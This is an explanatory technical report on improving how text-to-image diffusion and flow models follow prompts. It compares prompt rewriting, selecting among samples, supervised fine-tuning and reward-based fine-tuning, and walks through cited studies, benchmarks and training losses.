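# Fine-tuning image generators on human preferences, compared with prompt engineering and supervised fine-tuning

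## Four ways to make an image generator follow a request

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or FLUX, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image in many small steps, with the prompt guiding each step. Many recent open generators are flow models, which work in nearly the same way, and the name "diffusion model" often covers both.

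Image generators produce convincing photographs more reliably than they follow instructions. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check images from eight models against prompts with three to ten elements each. An element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. The best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the elements right but the whole prompt right only 35.8% of the time. It drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the correct relative position only 60% of the time.

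Position is convenient to study because anyone can check it. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) ran the prompt "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella" through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model from 2024. Their automatic checker accepted none of the first 32 images and four of the first 128.

### From the prompt to the picture

A separate network, the text encoder, first converts the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the words in their context. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses two kinds of text encoder: CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, and T5, which learned from text alone.

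Then the program draws a seed, the random noise that is the starting point for the picture. The generator network takes the current noisy image x, the time t and the encoded prompt c, and outputs a velocity v(x, t, c), the rate at which each number in the image should change to turn the noise into a picture. The sampler updates the image by a small step at this velocity and calls the network again. Zhang and Liu used 25 steps.

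At each step the sampler usually computes two velocities, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v(empty) + w · (v(prompt) − v(empty))

This is called guidance, and w is its strength. Zhang and Liu set w to 4.5 in their runs. A larger w makes the image follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety somewhat.

After the seed is chosen, nothing in this procedure is random. The same seed and prompt give the same picture, and a new seed gives a new one. The model draws a cup left of an umbrella on roughly 3% of seeds, so asking whether it "can" draw one is a little misleading.

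### Where the request gets lost

The wording is one possible cause. An umbrella has no face, so most people will read "left of" from the viewer's side. If the umbrella were a man, the phrase might mean his left. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *CoMPaSS*, found both usages in the captions of three large training sets, along with captions that use "right" in phrases like "the right choice". A model trained on such captions gets inconsistent evidence about what the word means, even when the user's request is clear.

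The model also sees few captions that say where things are. Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, counted spatial words in common image-caption collections. "Left" appeared in 0.16% of captions in COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, and in 0.27% of those in LAION, which is collected from the web. People who caption a photograph name what is in it but seldom mention which side it is on. Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset*, suspected the same cause. They fine-tuned two Stable Diffusion models on generated captions that do state positions, and scores on a spatial benchmark rose by up to nine points. This is decent evidence that the scarcity of such captions is part of the cause.

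The text encoder may lose the instruction before the generator receives it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested this with 6,320 prompts of the form "A to the left of B". For each prompt, they wrote a true rewording ("B to the right of A") and two false variants, then checked which of the three had the encoding most similar to the original's. The true rewording was closest in 4.84% of cases with T5 and at most 0.03% with the CLIP encoders. But this test measures overall similarity, and two encodings can be very similar while still differing in a way the generator could use. In Zhang and Liu's training runs, T5's output was computed in advance and held fixed, and training the generator alone raised the success rate on position prompts with familiar objects from 17% to 54%, which suggests that the encodings do differ in a usable way.

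Finally, the training objective was never a measure of what people want from a picture, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) concludes. During training, the developer mixes an image from the web with noise and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its predicted velocity, given the caption. The network learns what images with such captions tend to look like. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) points out that this optimises likelihood, which need not mean faithfulness to the prompt, especially for rare or complex requests. If hardly any captions contain "left", ignoring the word adds almost nothing to the network's total training error.

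When a prompt places a cup beside other objects, the model can omit or repeat an object, or arrange the objects incorrectly. Across the 19 "left of" prompts that Zhang and Liu tested, the untrained model drew both objects exactly once in 37% of images, and it arranged them correctly in only 21% of those. With "above", it got the arrangement right 62% of the time, so its accuracy varies with the position word.

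### Four responses to one prompt

The easiest method to try is rewording the prompt. A user might write "a wide photo with a white cup at the left edge and, well apart from it, an open umbrella at the right edge". A language model can also reword prompts automatically. Promptist, one of the rewriters compared in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), is a small language model of 117 million parameters that its developers trained for this purpose without changing the image model. Rewording can help a lot. When Kamath and colleagues fed expanded prompts to FLUX.1-dev, the share of images that people judged correct on an older, easier benchmark rose from 73.1% to 95.3%.

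The user can also leave the prompt alone, generate several images and keep a good one. With a success rate of 4 in 128, it takes about 73 images to have a 90% chance of at least one correct cup, though this figure is rough because it rests on only four successes. A person or a program must then pick out the correct image. Lamba and colleagues note that this approach takes more computation per image and leaves the model unchanged.

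A developer has options that a user lacks. One is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen images with accurate captions. For this request, the images would plainly show one thing to the left of another, and the captions would mention it. The set can be small. Chatterjee and colleagues raised the spatial score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the benchmark T2I-CompBench from 0.151 to 0.213 by fine-tuning it on 444 images, each with more than 18 objects in it. Commercial practice looks similar but broader. According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers picked priority domains, curated images for each, and had a vision-language model write all the captions.

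The other option is reward fine-tuning. The developer has the model generate many images, scores each one, and changes the weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements, or from a programmed reward such as an object detector. After training with the detector as the reward, the model drew the cup to the left of the umbrella in all 32 images, although the cup prompt was not in the training set. The same detector judged whether the cup was in the right place, and Zhang and Liu did not have people check the images.

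Reward fine-tuning needs a lot of generated images. The developers of the image model *Lens* (2026) collected 8,406 prompts with a scoring rubric for each. At every training step, the model generated 24 new images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images in total.

| Response | What it changes | What it needs | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | The text that goes in | Practice, or a language model to do the rewriting | The user, at every request; with a rewriter, the developer once plus a small cost per request |
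| Draw several and select | Which image the user keeps | A person or an automatic scorer | Whoever runs the model, at every request |
| Fine-tune on chosen images | The model's weights | Hundreds of well-captioned images or many more | The developer, once |
| Fine-tune against a reward | The model's weights | Prompts, a scorer and very many generated images | The developer, once per round of training |

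A developer can combine these methods. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by preference-based training as the standard order, and a company can also put a prompt rewriter in front of the resulting model. The last column still matters because a cost per image grows with use while the cost of a training run does not, so a company with millions of users has good reason to pay for training. Someone with access only to a finished product can only reword prompts and select from the resulting images.

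### Three things "what the user wanted" can mean

So far the request has looked like a checklist of the prompt's literal content: a cup, an umbrella, and one to the left of the other. This is the easiest sense of user intent to test.

The user also had wishes that they did not write down. Presumably the cup should be whole and the sky free of gibberish lettering. Whether a table or a passer-by is welcome depends on the person and the purpose, and the same survey observes that thousands of valid images can satisfy one prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* when they built a penalty for unrequested additions. A flower added to "a country road in an Impressionist style" is fair artistic licence, but clutter spoils a minimalist scene. They had a language model sort prompts into strict,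 neutral and open, and applied the penalty only to the strict ones. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, they agreed with the classifier 77.8% of the time, which suggests that a prompt alone often doesn't make clear how literally its author meant it.

The third sense is what most raters like. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare two images and choose one. Such votes are very good evidence of composition and polish, but much weaker evidence of whether every requested object is present. An attractive image could easily win even if the cup is on the wrong side. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on preference scores alone, the scores kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell.

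An image generator often improves in one of these senses but not in another, so a claim of "better alignment with user intent" means little unless the reader knows which sense was measured.

### What the common scores measure

GenEval is a set of 553 short template prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector is used to check whether each image is correct. For "left of", GenEval compares the centres of the two detected boxes and requires a minimum gap. CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image. PickScore is the output of a reward model trained on people's choices between images for the same prompt. Text-reading accuracy is the share of images in which a character-recognition program recovers exactly the words quoted in the prompt.

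GenEval and text-reading accuracy test whether an image shows what the prompt explicitly asks for, and CLIP score tests this more loosely. PickScore estimates which images raters prefer. None of these metrics was designed to test whether an image meets wishes the user left out of the prompt.

This report often cites GenEval scores, which have become less reliable because generated images have changed while GenEval's detector has not. In *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the detector agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, compared with 88% agreement between annotators. CLIP score reached 80% and fell furthest behind on position and counting. Kamath and colleagues found that by 2025 GenEval was marking good images wrong, and that it scored one leading model 17.7 points below its human score. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a GPT-5.5 audit passing 190 of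 227 images that GenEval had rejected. Because that auditor is also a model, the human study should carry more weight.

This is also relevant to the cup example. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a larger model from the same family as the one in the example, GenEval's score was 7.4 points below human judgement. Zhang and Liu also used a stricter rule than the official one, rejecting any picture with a second cup. A person might have accepted a few of the pictures that failed, but the jump to 32 out of 32 is far too large to be explained that way.

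### Where the disagreement lies

Everyone can agree that the trained model handles the cup better, but there is disagreement about how far that result generalises. The disagreement centres on four questions.

Different rewards capture different kinds of instruction. A detector can check whether one object is to the left of another, but no detector checks whether an image follows the instruction "make it feel like the last day of a holiday". Human votes can reflect mood, but a missing umbrella may barely affect them, even if the prompt included one.

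Training raised the success rate from 4 in 128 images to 32 in 32. This could mean that training selected for images the model could already produce, in which case a user could have got the same picture without training by generating many images and choosing among them with a good scorer. It could also mean that training added an ability by teaching the model to use a word it had mostly ignored.

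A developer can train on only a limited number of objects and phrasings. Users will ask for other things in their own words, so it matters how far the gains from training carry over to those requests.

Once a model has trained hard against a reward, the reward may no longer reflect what the user wanted. After training, Zhang and Liu's example prompts about position produce correct images, but with a plain background and nearly the same composition on every seed. The detector doesn't penalize this sameness, though a user who asked for eight pictures in order to have a choice might object to it.

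## The case for changing the prompt

Fine-tuning can teach a model to draw the cup correctly but make it produce nearly the same picture every time. People who favour prompting would rather keep the weights as they are and change the prompt, which needs no training and works on commercial products whose weights the user can't access.

A change of wording also affects only the image it was written for. If a user adds "golden hour light" to one request, the next request still goes to an unchanged model. Fine-tuning changes the response to every request, including those where the change is unwelcome. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion on preference scores and found that it sometimes drew richly detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

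A reward model learns from many raters and favours what they tend to like, which may not be what a particular user wants. Someone typing a prompt can look at the picture, notice that the umbrella is the wrong red, and fix that. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) argue that software that rewrites prompts automatically also captures the preferences of a population and may fail the individual.

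### How much of an upgrade comes from the users

The best evidence that ordinary people's wording matters comes from a preregistered experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025). In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people online and gave each of them one of 15 target images to reproduce by prompting. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image finished in the top fifth. After the researchers dropped people who made too few attempts, kept repeating one prompt or skipped the final survey, 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts remained.

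The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three OpenAI systems without telling them which. The first group used DALL-E 2. The second used its successor, DALL-E 3, with the interface's normal prompt rewriting, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrites each prompt first and usually adds detail. The third group also used DALL-E 3, but the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone, which removed most but not all of the rewriting.

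The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their CLIP similarity to the target image. People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. The change of model may not explain all of the gain, because the DALL-E 3 users also wrote different prompts. Their prompts were 24% longer on average and had about the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

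A better model and better prompts had arrived together. To separate them, the researchers replayed old prompts on the new model. They took what people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran it on DALL-E 3. Nobody had written these prompts with DALL-E 3 in front of them, so any improvement had to come from the model. They then compared the result with the prompts that DALL-E 3 users had written for themselves. If Q(m, p) is the average similarity when model m draws from prompts p, the total gain splits like this:

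Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

The gain from the model came to 0.0084, or 51% of the total, and the gain from people adapting their prompts came to 0.0079, or about 49%. The evidence for the model's gain is overwhelming, but the gain from prompts has a p-value of 0.024, so its true share could be a good deal smaller or larger. Still, the participants were not expert prompters, and the researchers found no reliable difference between weak and strong performers in how much adapting their prompts helped.

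The group with automatic rewriting did worse. It beat DALL-E 2 by only 0.0069, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the upgrade (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or shifted the meaning.

I would be tempted to conclude that people should write their own prompts, but the task was an unusual one.

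Someone copying a particular picture knows exactly what belongs in it, but GPT-4 had only the prompt. A person who types "a birthday card for my aunt" without a specific picture in mind may welcome GPT-4's additions.

Newer models have long since overtaken both versions of DALL-E, and Jahani and colleagues note that they studied only one upgrade. Automatic rewriting has done better in later measurements, at least when the goal is to satisfy a short written prompt, as when Kamath and colleagues gave FLUX.1-dev expanded prompts. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that when language models reasoned before rewriting prompts, larger models generally did better, although one with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion.

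Wen and colleagues tried to give users more control without making them type more. Their program starts from a rough request such as "an app icon for hiking" and asks questions with pictures as the possible answers, such as whether the main element should be a mountain, a boot or a trail. It records each choice as a requirement that the user can edit, then picks the next question to remove as much of the remaining uncertainty as possible. Finally, it turns the requirements into a prompt. In a study with 128 people working on tasks of their own, participants rated the results 19.8% closer to what they had intended than with ordinary prompting, and reported no extra workload. These are self-reports about a tool that the researchers built themselves, but they do measure whether each person got the picture they wanted. The approach may also help people who don't yet know what they want. According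 to *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), most prompt-refinement tools work well only for users who start with a concrete direction.

### Teaching a language model to reword

Promptist, the small rewriter mentioned earlier, shows how automatic rewriting works. To build it, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, started with 90,000 prompts that people had polished by hand and posted on a public website. They made plain versions of these prompts by stripping out the style terms or having a language model rephrase the text, which gave them 360,000 pairs. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce the polished version from the plain one. Their GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure of 117 million in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* presumably refers to a smaller version.

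Copying polished prompts only teaches the rewriter habits that people already have. In the second stage, the rewriter proposed its own rewordings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew three images from each, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring rewordings more likely. For a user's prompt x and a rewording y, the reward was:

R(x, y) = looks + faithfulness − 0.2 · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

- looks = A(images from y) − A(images from x), where A is an aesthetic score from a network trained on human ratings
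- faithfulness = min(20 · CLIP(x, images from y) − 5.6, 0)

The last term of R is a KL penalty on the rewriter π for moving away from π₀, the version from the first stage. The faithfulness term is negative when the CLIP similarity between the images and the original request is below 0.28, and zero otherwise. Once the similarity reaches 0.28, following the request more closely therefore doesn't increase the reward, whereas making the images prettier always does.

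Reinforcement learning raised the average improvement in reward from 0.29 to 0.36 on prompts like those in the first stage, and from 0.28 to 0.48 on ordinary image captions. Human annotators generally preferred the resulting images to those from the original prompts. But the rewordings heavily favor one kind of beauty. For example, Promptist added "hyperdetailed, artstation, cgsociety, 8 k" to "Several railroad tracks with one train passing by". ArtStation and CGSociety are websites for digital artists. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) found that Promptist lowered the score for how well images matched the original prompt by more than three points on both generators they tried, which is unsurprising given the reward.

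Mañas and colleagues built a rewriter called OPT2I that aims at faithfulness and requires no training. It works through a loop for each request:

1. The generator draws four images from the user's prompt.
2. A scorer breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a bike?", and a vision model answers them for each image.
3. A language model receives the best prompts so far with their scores and proposes five new ones.
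4. The generator draws images from these, and the scorer judges them against the user's original prompt.

The loop stops at a perfect score or after 30 rounds. On difficult prompts it raised the score by up to 24.9 points, but most of this gain came from trying many rewordings. When the language model wrote the same number of paraphrases without feedback and the program kept the best one, the score rose by 22.2 points. Part of each gain is probably luck, since the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

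OPT2I is slow and depends on an imperfect scorer. It took about 10 minutes per request on everyday captions and 28 on hard ones, using an older data-centre graphics card. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised prompt reached a perfect score while the images still had the wrong number of teacups. The optimised prompts did produce a more varied but somewhat less realistic set of images than the originals. With 600 images per method, OPT2I also beat picking the best images generated from the original prompt.

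A rewriter that has learned to do this in advance can avoid the long search. But a language model trained only on text can write a fluent description that makes a poor picture. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) finds this weakness in most existing rewriters. In *RePrompt*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed it by training the rewriter with scores for the images its prompts produced. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, a small open language model, on 8,000 prompts, then used another 1,000 for reinforcement learning. For each of these 1,000, the rewriter reasoned about the scene and wrote four candidate prompts, and FLUX.1-dev, with its weights frozen, drew an image from each. Half of the image score came from a reward model called ImageReward, and half from a vision-language model that checked the content. Two further terms in the reward enforced format and length. Training made the rewriter more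 likely to produce the candidates that scored above their group's average. The whole run took about six hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

The GenEval scores of FLUX.1-dev show what the training added:

| Who wrote the final prompt | Position | Counting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original prompt) | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
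| RePrompt | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The position score more than tripled without any change to the generator. The trained rewriter turned "a dog above a cow" into a scene where that arrangement makes sense, with the dog in the air and a high camera angle. Untrained rewriters also improved position but made counting worse.

These numbers somewhat overstate RePrompt's benefit, because Wu and colleagues built the training prompts from GenEval's own sentence templates, with different objects. On T2I-CompBench, which has more complex prompts, the spatial score rose less, from 0.249 to 0.330. The rewriter also helped other generators without further training, raising Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.69 to 0.75 on GenEval and PixArt-Σ, a smaller model, from 0.54 to 0.62. The *Boogu-Image-0.1* developers argue that different generators need different rewriters, since some lean towards photographs and others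 towards illustration. That could be consistent with RePrompt's results if advice about layout transfers more easily than advice about style.

All three rewriters depend on an automatic score, and two learn from it by reinforcement learning, as a fine-tuned generator might. So the dispute between prompting and reward fine-tuning is largely about what to train. Training a rewriter leaves the generator unchanged and produces prompts that users can read and correct, if the product shows them. But rewriting prompts can lower the scores of generators already tuned on a reward, which is why *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rewriter and the generator together.

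### Prompt search and fine-tuning on the same reward

Comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning are often unfair because the model is trained on the score used to compare them, while the prompt's author has never seen that score. Clark and colleagues avoided this by using the same score to develop both. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score that runs from 1 to 10, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. For prompting, they ran a partly automated search over various templates. The best was "A stunning beautiful oil painting of a {:}, cinematic lighting, golden hour light", with the animal's name in place of "{:}".

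They plotted the template's score alongside those of the fine-tuned models but didn't give the number. The only score in their text is 7.4, which DDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, reached after 50,000 scored images. Fine-tuning has an advantage in this comparison because it can keep changing the weights for as long as the score rises, while a prompt search can only find images that the original model already produces for some wording. But the fine-tuned models improved at first and eventually produced very similar high-scoring images, so a higher score was not always a better result.

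A prompt chosen for its high score, like the winning template, can also depart from the request, since someone who typed the name of an animal didn't ask for an oil painting at sunset. But anyone can spot the words "oil painting" and delete them. People with access to the weights have comparable control. Clark and colleagues trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and could smoothly weaken its effect by scaling it down. A small training run took about an hour and a half on four of Google's AI chips, so cost is a weak argument against fine-tuning for someone who holds the weights. Control is a stronger argument, because a scaled-down LoRA still applies the same taste to every request.

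### Can wording supply a missing ability?

The main objection to prompting is that a prompt can't make a model draw something it is unable to draw. Jahani and colleagues' replay supports this. The longer prompts written by DALL-E 3 users helped DALL-E 3, but on DALL-E 2 they produced images that were not detectably closer to the target than those from DALL-E 2 users' own prompts.

Counting is a harder test. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 image generators on prompts for between 1 and 15 objects, such as "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style". Each model had four tries per prompt and passed if any of the four images had the right number of objects, as judged by five graduate students. Even so, the best model, Google's Imagen 3, passed only 43% of the time, and most models passed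 less than 10% of the time once the number exceeded ten. Rewording the prompts to break a large number into smaller groups generally didn't help.

Defenders of prompting can reply that Guo and colleagues tried only simple rewordings, on models that are now old, and that a failed prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. RePrompt raised FLUX.1-dev's position score from 0.18 to 0.62 by improving the prompts, without changing the model's weights. Much of the model's apparent failure to understand "above" and "left of" was therefore due to the wording, which nobody could have known without trying better prompts.

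This reply is good for position but much weaker for counting. RePrompt raised the counting score only from 0.75 to 0.77, and Wu and colleagues list counting among their method's limitations. Someone who needs exactly 13 chairs and can't get them by rewording the prompt has to wait for a better generator or have somebody change the weights of this one.

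## The case for supervised fine-tuning on chosen images

The simplest way to teach a generator to draw exactly 13 chairs is to collect photographs of 13 chairs, caption them with the number, and train the model on them. In principle, a developer can use this method to teach anything that somebody can illustrate, without writing a program that counts chairs or asking thousands of people which picture they prefer.

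Supervised fine-tuning also uses a fixed set of images and no reward score. The set may contain an ugly picture or a wrong caption, but the developer can check for these before training starts. When a developer trains against a reward instead, the model keeps producing new images, and some of them may earn a high score for the wrong reason.

### The training loss

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, the long first phase on images from the web: the network sees an image mixed with noise and predicts the velocity. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report on an open generator from Alibaba with six billion parameters, lets t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image:

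x_t = t · image + (1 − t) · noise

loss = average of ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (image − noise)‖²

Here v is the velocity the network outputs. The correct velocity is image − noise, because moving at that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 turns this noise into this image. The double bars mean the program squares the error in every number and adds up the results. Suppose one number is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. The correct velocity is 1.2, and at t = 0.25 the network receives −0.1. If it outputs 1.0, the error is 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss.

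Supervised fine-tuning mostly changes which images and captions go into the average. Some developers also change how often each t comes up. Pretraining usually samples t mostly from the middle of its range, but *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) sampled it evenly during fine-tuning, which trained the network more on the late steps where fine detail appears.

### A few thousand very good photographs

The best-known test of this method for general image quality is *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at Meta pretrained a diffusion model on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000. To choose the 2,000, they started with billions of images and used automatic filters for offensive content, resolution, popularity and other criteria to cut the pool to 200,000. Trained annotators reduced those to 20,000 by removing anything mediocre. Specialists who knew the principles of photography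 then kept only the pictures they judged to be among the best they had seen of their subject. People wrote all 2,000 captions.

To measure the effect, the researchers showed five annotators pairs of images without the prompt, one from before the fine-tuning and one from after. On 1,600 standard test prompts, the annotators found the fine-tuned model's image more appealing 82.9% of the time and the original's 15.4%. On 2,100 prompts modelled on what real users type, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%.

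A much smaller set would have produced most of the improvement. Against SDXL, a leading open model of the time, the untuned model won 24.8% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on 100 random images from the set raised this to 60.3%, on 1,000 to 63.2%, and on all 2,000 to 67.0%. A hundred photographs can't teach a model much about the world, so these numbers fit the researchers' explanation that the pretrained model could already make beautiful images and fine-tuning restricted it to them. That would also limit what the method can do, and Dai and colleagues warn that objects the model learned badly in pretraining may still come out badly.

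They also had to stop training early. At 64 images a step and at most 15,000 steps, the model saw each photograph up to 480 times, and the loss was still falling when they ended the run. Further training would have overfitted the model to the set and damaged its range of concepts. So the loss, like a reward, is a score that training can exploit, because past some point the model gets worse as the loss improves. This is less worrying than a bad reward because the developer knows roughly what failure to expect, namely images that resemble the training set too closely.

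Developers still choose images by hand, though often with narrower aims. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using human annotation to fix particular weaknesses in Qwen-Image, an open generator also from Alibaba. The images had to be clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic. Some sets are now much larger. *NextStep-1* (2025) describes one with five million samples, although these also cover image editing and step-by-step reasoning about the prompt, and some of the images came from other groups' generators.

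Such careful selection can also reduce variety. *Visual Generation in the New Era* warns that longer supervised training makes images sharper but more conventional, as the model converges on the most common patterns in the training set. *Z-Image* lists diversity scores on the OneIG benchmark of 0.429 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.197 for Qwen-Image and 0.194 for its own model. Supervised fine-tuning can't be the only cause of this gap, since the models differ in nearly everything, and part of Stable Diffusion 1.5's variety came from not following the prompt.

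Alibaba's developers took two precautions against this narrowing when they trained Z-Image. They computed how rare each concept was in the data and showed the model rare ones more often, so that it would not forget them while it learned to make cleaner pictures. They also fine-tuned several copies, some leaning towards strict instruction-following and others towards beauty, and averaged the weights:

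θ_final = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …

where each θ is the full set of weights of one copy and each α is its share. They report that the merged model was more reliable across different prompts than any single copy.

### Captions that mention what matters

Training on beautiful photographs does little to help a model place the cup and the umbrella correctly if the captions leave out which is on the left. When OpenAI built DALL-E 3 in 2023, it addressed this by training a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions and replacing most of the images' original web text with them. OpenAI did this in the main training rather than in fine-tuning, but Chatterjee et al. and Salaberria et al. later applied the same idea in their fine-tuning experiments on position.

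Emu shows a hint of the same effect. When Dai and colleagues asked three annotators which image matched the prompt better, the fine-tuned model won 36.7% to 21.0% on the standard prompts and 47.9% to 18.5% on the user-style ones; the rest were ties. Nobody had selected the photographs to improve prompt matching. The researchers suspect the improvement came from the handwritten captions, which were much cleaner than those in the pretraining data, but they didn't test this by fine-tuning on the same pictures with poor captions.

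Machine-written captions have since become routine. *Z-Image* presents their value as common knowledge, citing OpenAI's paper. ByteDance trained several captioning models for the later training stages of its generator Seedream. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) says their captions describe style, layout and aesthetics in professional terms so that the generator responds to those terms in prompts.

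A model trained on long captions may do badly with the short prompts that users type, such as "13 chairs". One remedy is to vary the captions. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes turning each caption into several versions that differ in style, detail and length. Z-Image's pretraining captions included tags and imitations of user prompts.

The other remedy is to put a rewriter in front of the generator. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) argues that such a rewriter should turn a request into the kind of text the generator saw in training, not just make it longer. Alibaba's developers adapted the generator instead. They kept their rewriter's weights fixed and passed every prompt through it during Z-Image's supervised fine-tuning, so the generator learned from the kind of text it would later receive. The need for this match may explain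 why a rewriter built for one generator can work poorly with another. It also makes prompting and supervised fine-tuning seem less like competing methods than the previous arguments suggested.

### One dog, or one painter's style

Supervised fine-tuning has its clearest advantage when a user wants images of something the model has never seen, such as the user's own dog, because a few photographs show the model directly what the dog looks like. No prompt can describe one particular dog well enough. Training with a reward would give the model little to learn from at first, because it would almost never draw that dog.

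DreamBooth, a method from 2022, does this by fine-tuning the generator on a handful of pictures of the subject, captioned with a rare word that serves as its name. The training also includes pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model, so that the fine-tuned model doesn't make every dog look like this one. The user can then ask for a picture of the named dog on the moon.

People often combine such training with LoRA, which researchers published in 2021 for language models. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction:

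W′ = W + B · A

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. The internal vectors in Z-Image have 3,840 numbers, so a square matrix of that width contains about 14.7 million weights. With r = 16, LoRA trains 122,880 numbers instead, less than 1% as many. A user can keep one file of these numbers for a dog and another for a watercolour style, and load either when needed.

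Both methods are old for this field, and newer generators make the training unnecessary for many requests. Qwen-Image accepts a picture along with the text and encodes it twice, once with a vision-language model that captures what is in it and once with an autoencoder that preserves its exact appearance. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* finds that the first encoding helps the model follow the instruction and the second helps it keep the subject looking the same. So a user can supply the photograph of the dog with the request. Fine-tuning probably still makes sense for a studio that needs the same character in thousands of images.

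### Training on the model's own best images

The chosen images can come from the model itself. A developer can generate many images, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best. The training step is still supervised, but the images are now chosen according to human preferences, so the distinction between supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning becomes less clear. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) lists preference models alongside human experts as ways earlier researchers picked their fine-tuning sets.

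Supervised fine-tuning makes poor use of judgements about whether people liked each image, because it learns only from the liked ones. The data that Li and colleagues used contained 237,530 liked images and 690,538 others. Their own method makes the generator more likely to produce the liked images and less likely to produce the others. Users preferred its images to those from a supervised fine-tuned version of the same generator. Its images also scored higher on PickScore in 72.8% of comparisons, but on a separate aesthetic score in only 56.4%.

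In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) compared supervised and reinforcement learning more directly by giving both the same reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA and scored images with the reward model ImageReward. They trained each model on a single prompt: "A green colored rabbit", "A cat and a dog", "Four wolves in the park" or "A dog on the moon".

The supervised version trained on 20,000 images from the original model, each weighted by its reward r. The reinforcement-learning version used the same number of images, but generated them with the model as it changed during training. Because the supervised method trains only on the original model's images, it can only shift probability among them.

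The researchers also gave each version a KL penalty, and much of their analysis concerns why it works differently in the two cases. In reinforcement learning it acts like a second reward. The program measures, on newly drawn images, how far each denoising step has moved from the original model's, and subtracts a multiple of this from the reward. Because the images are newly drawn, the penalty applies to any strange images the model starts to produce.

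In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty can only use the fixed set. Fan and colleagues derived two versions. Apart from a factor for the noise level, the loss for one image is:

- without a penalty: r · error
- KL-D: (r + γ) · error
- KL-O: r · error + γ · drift

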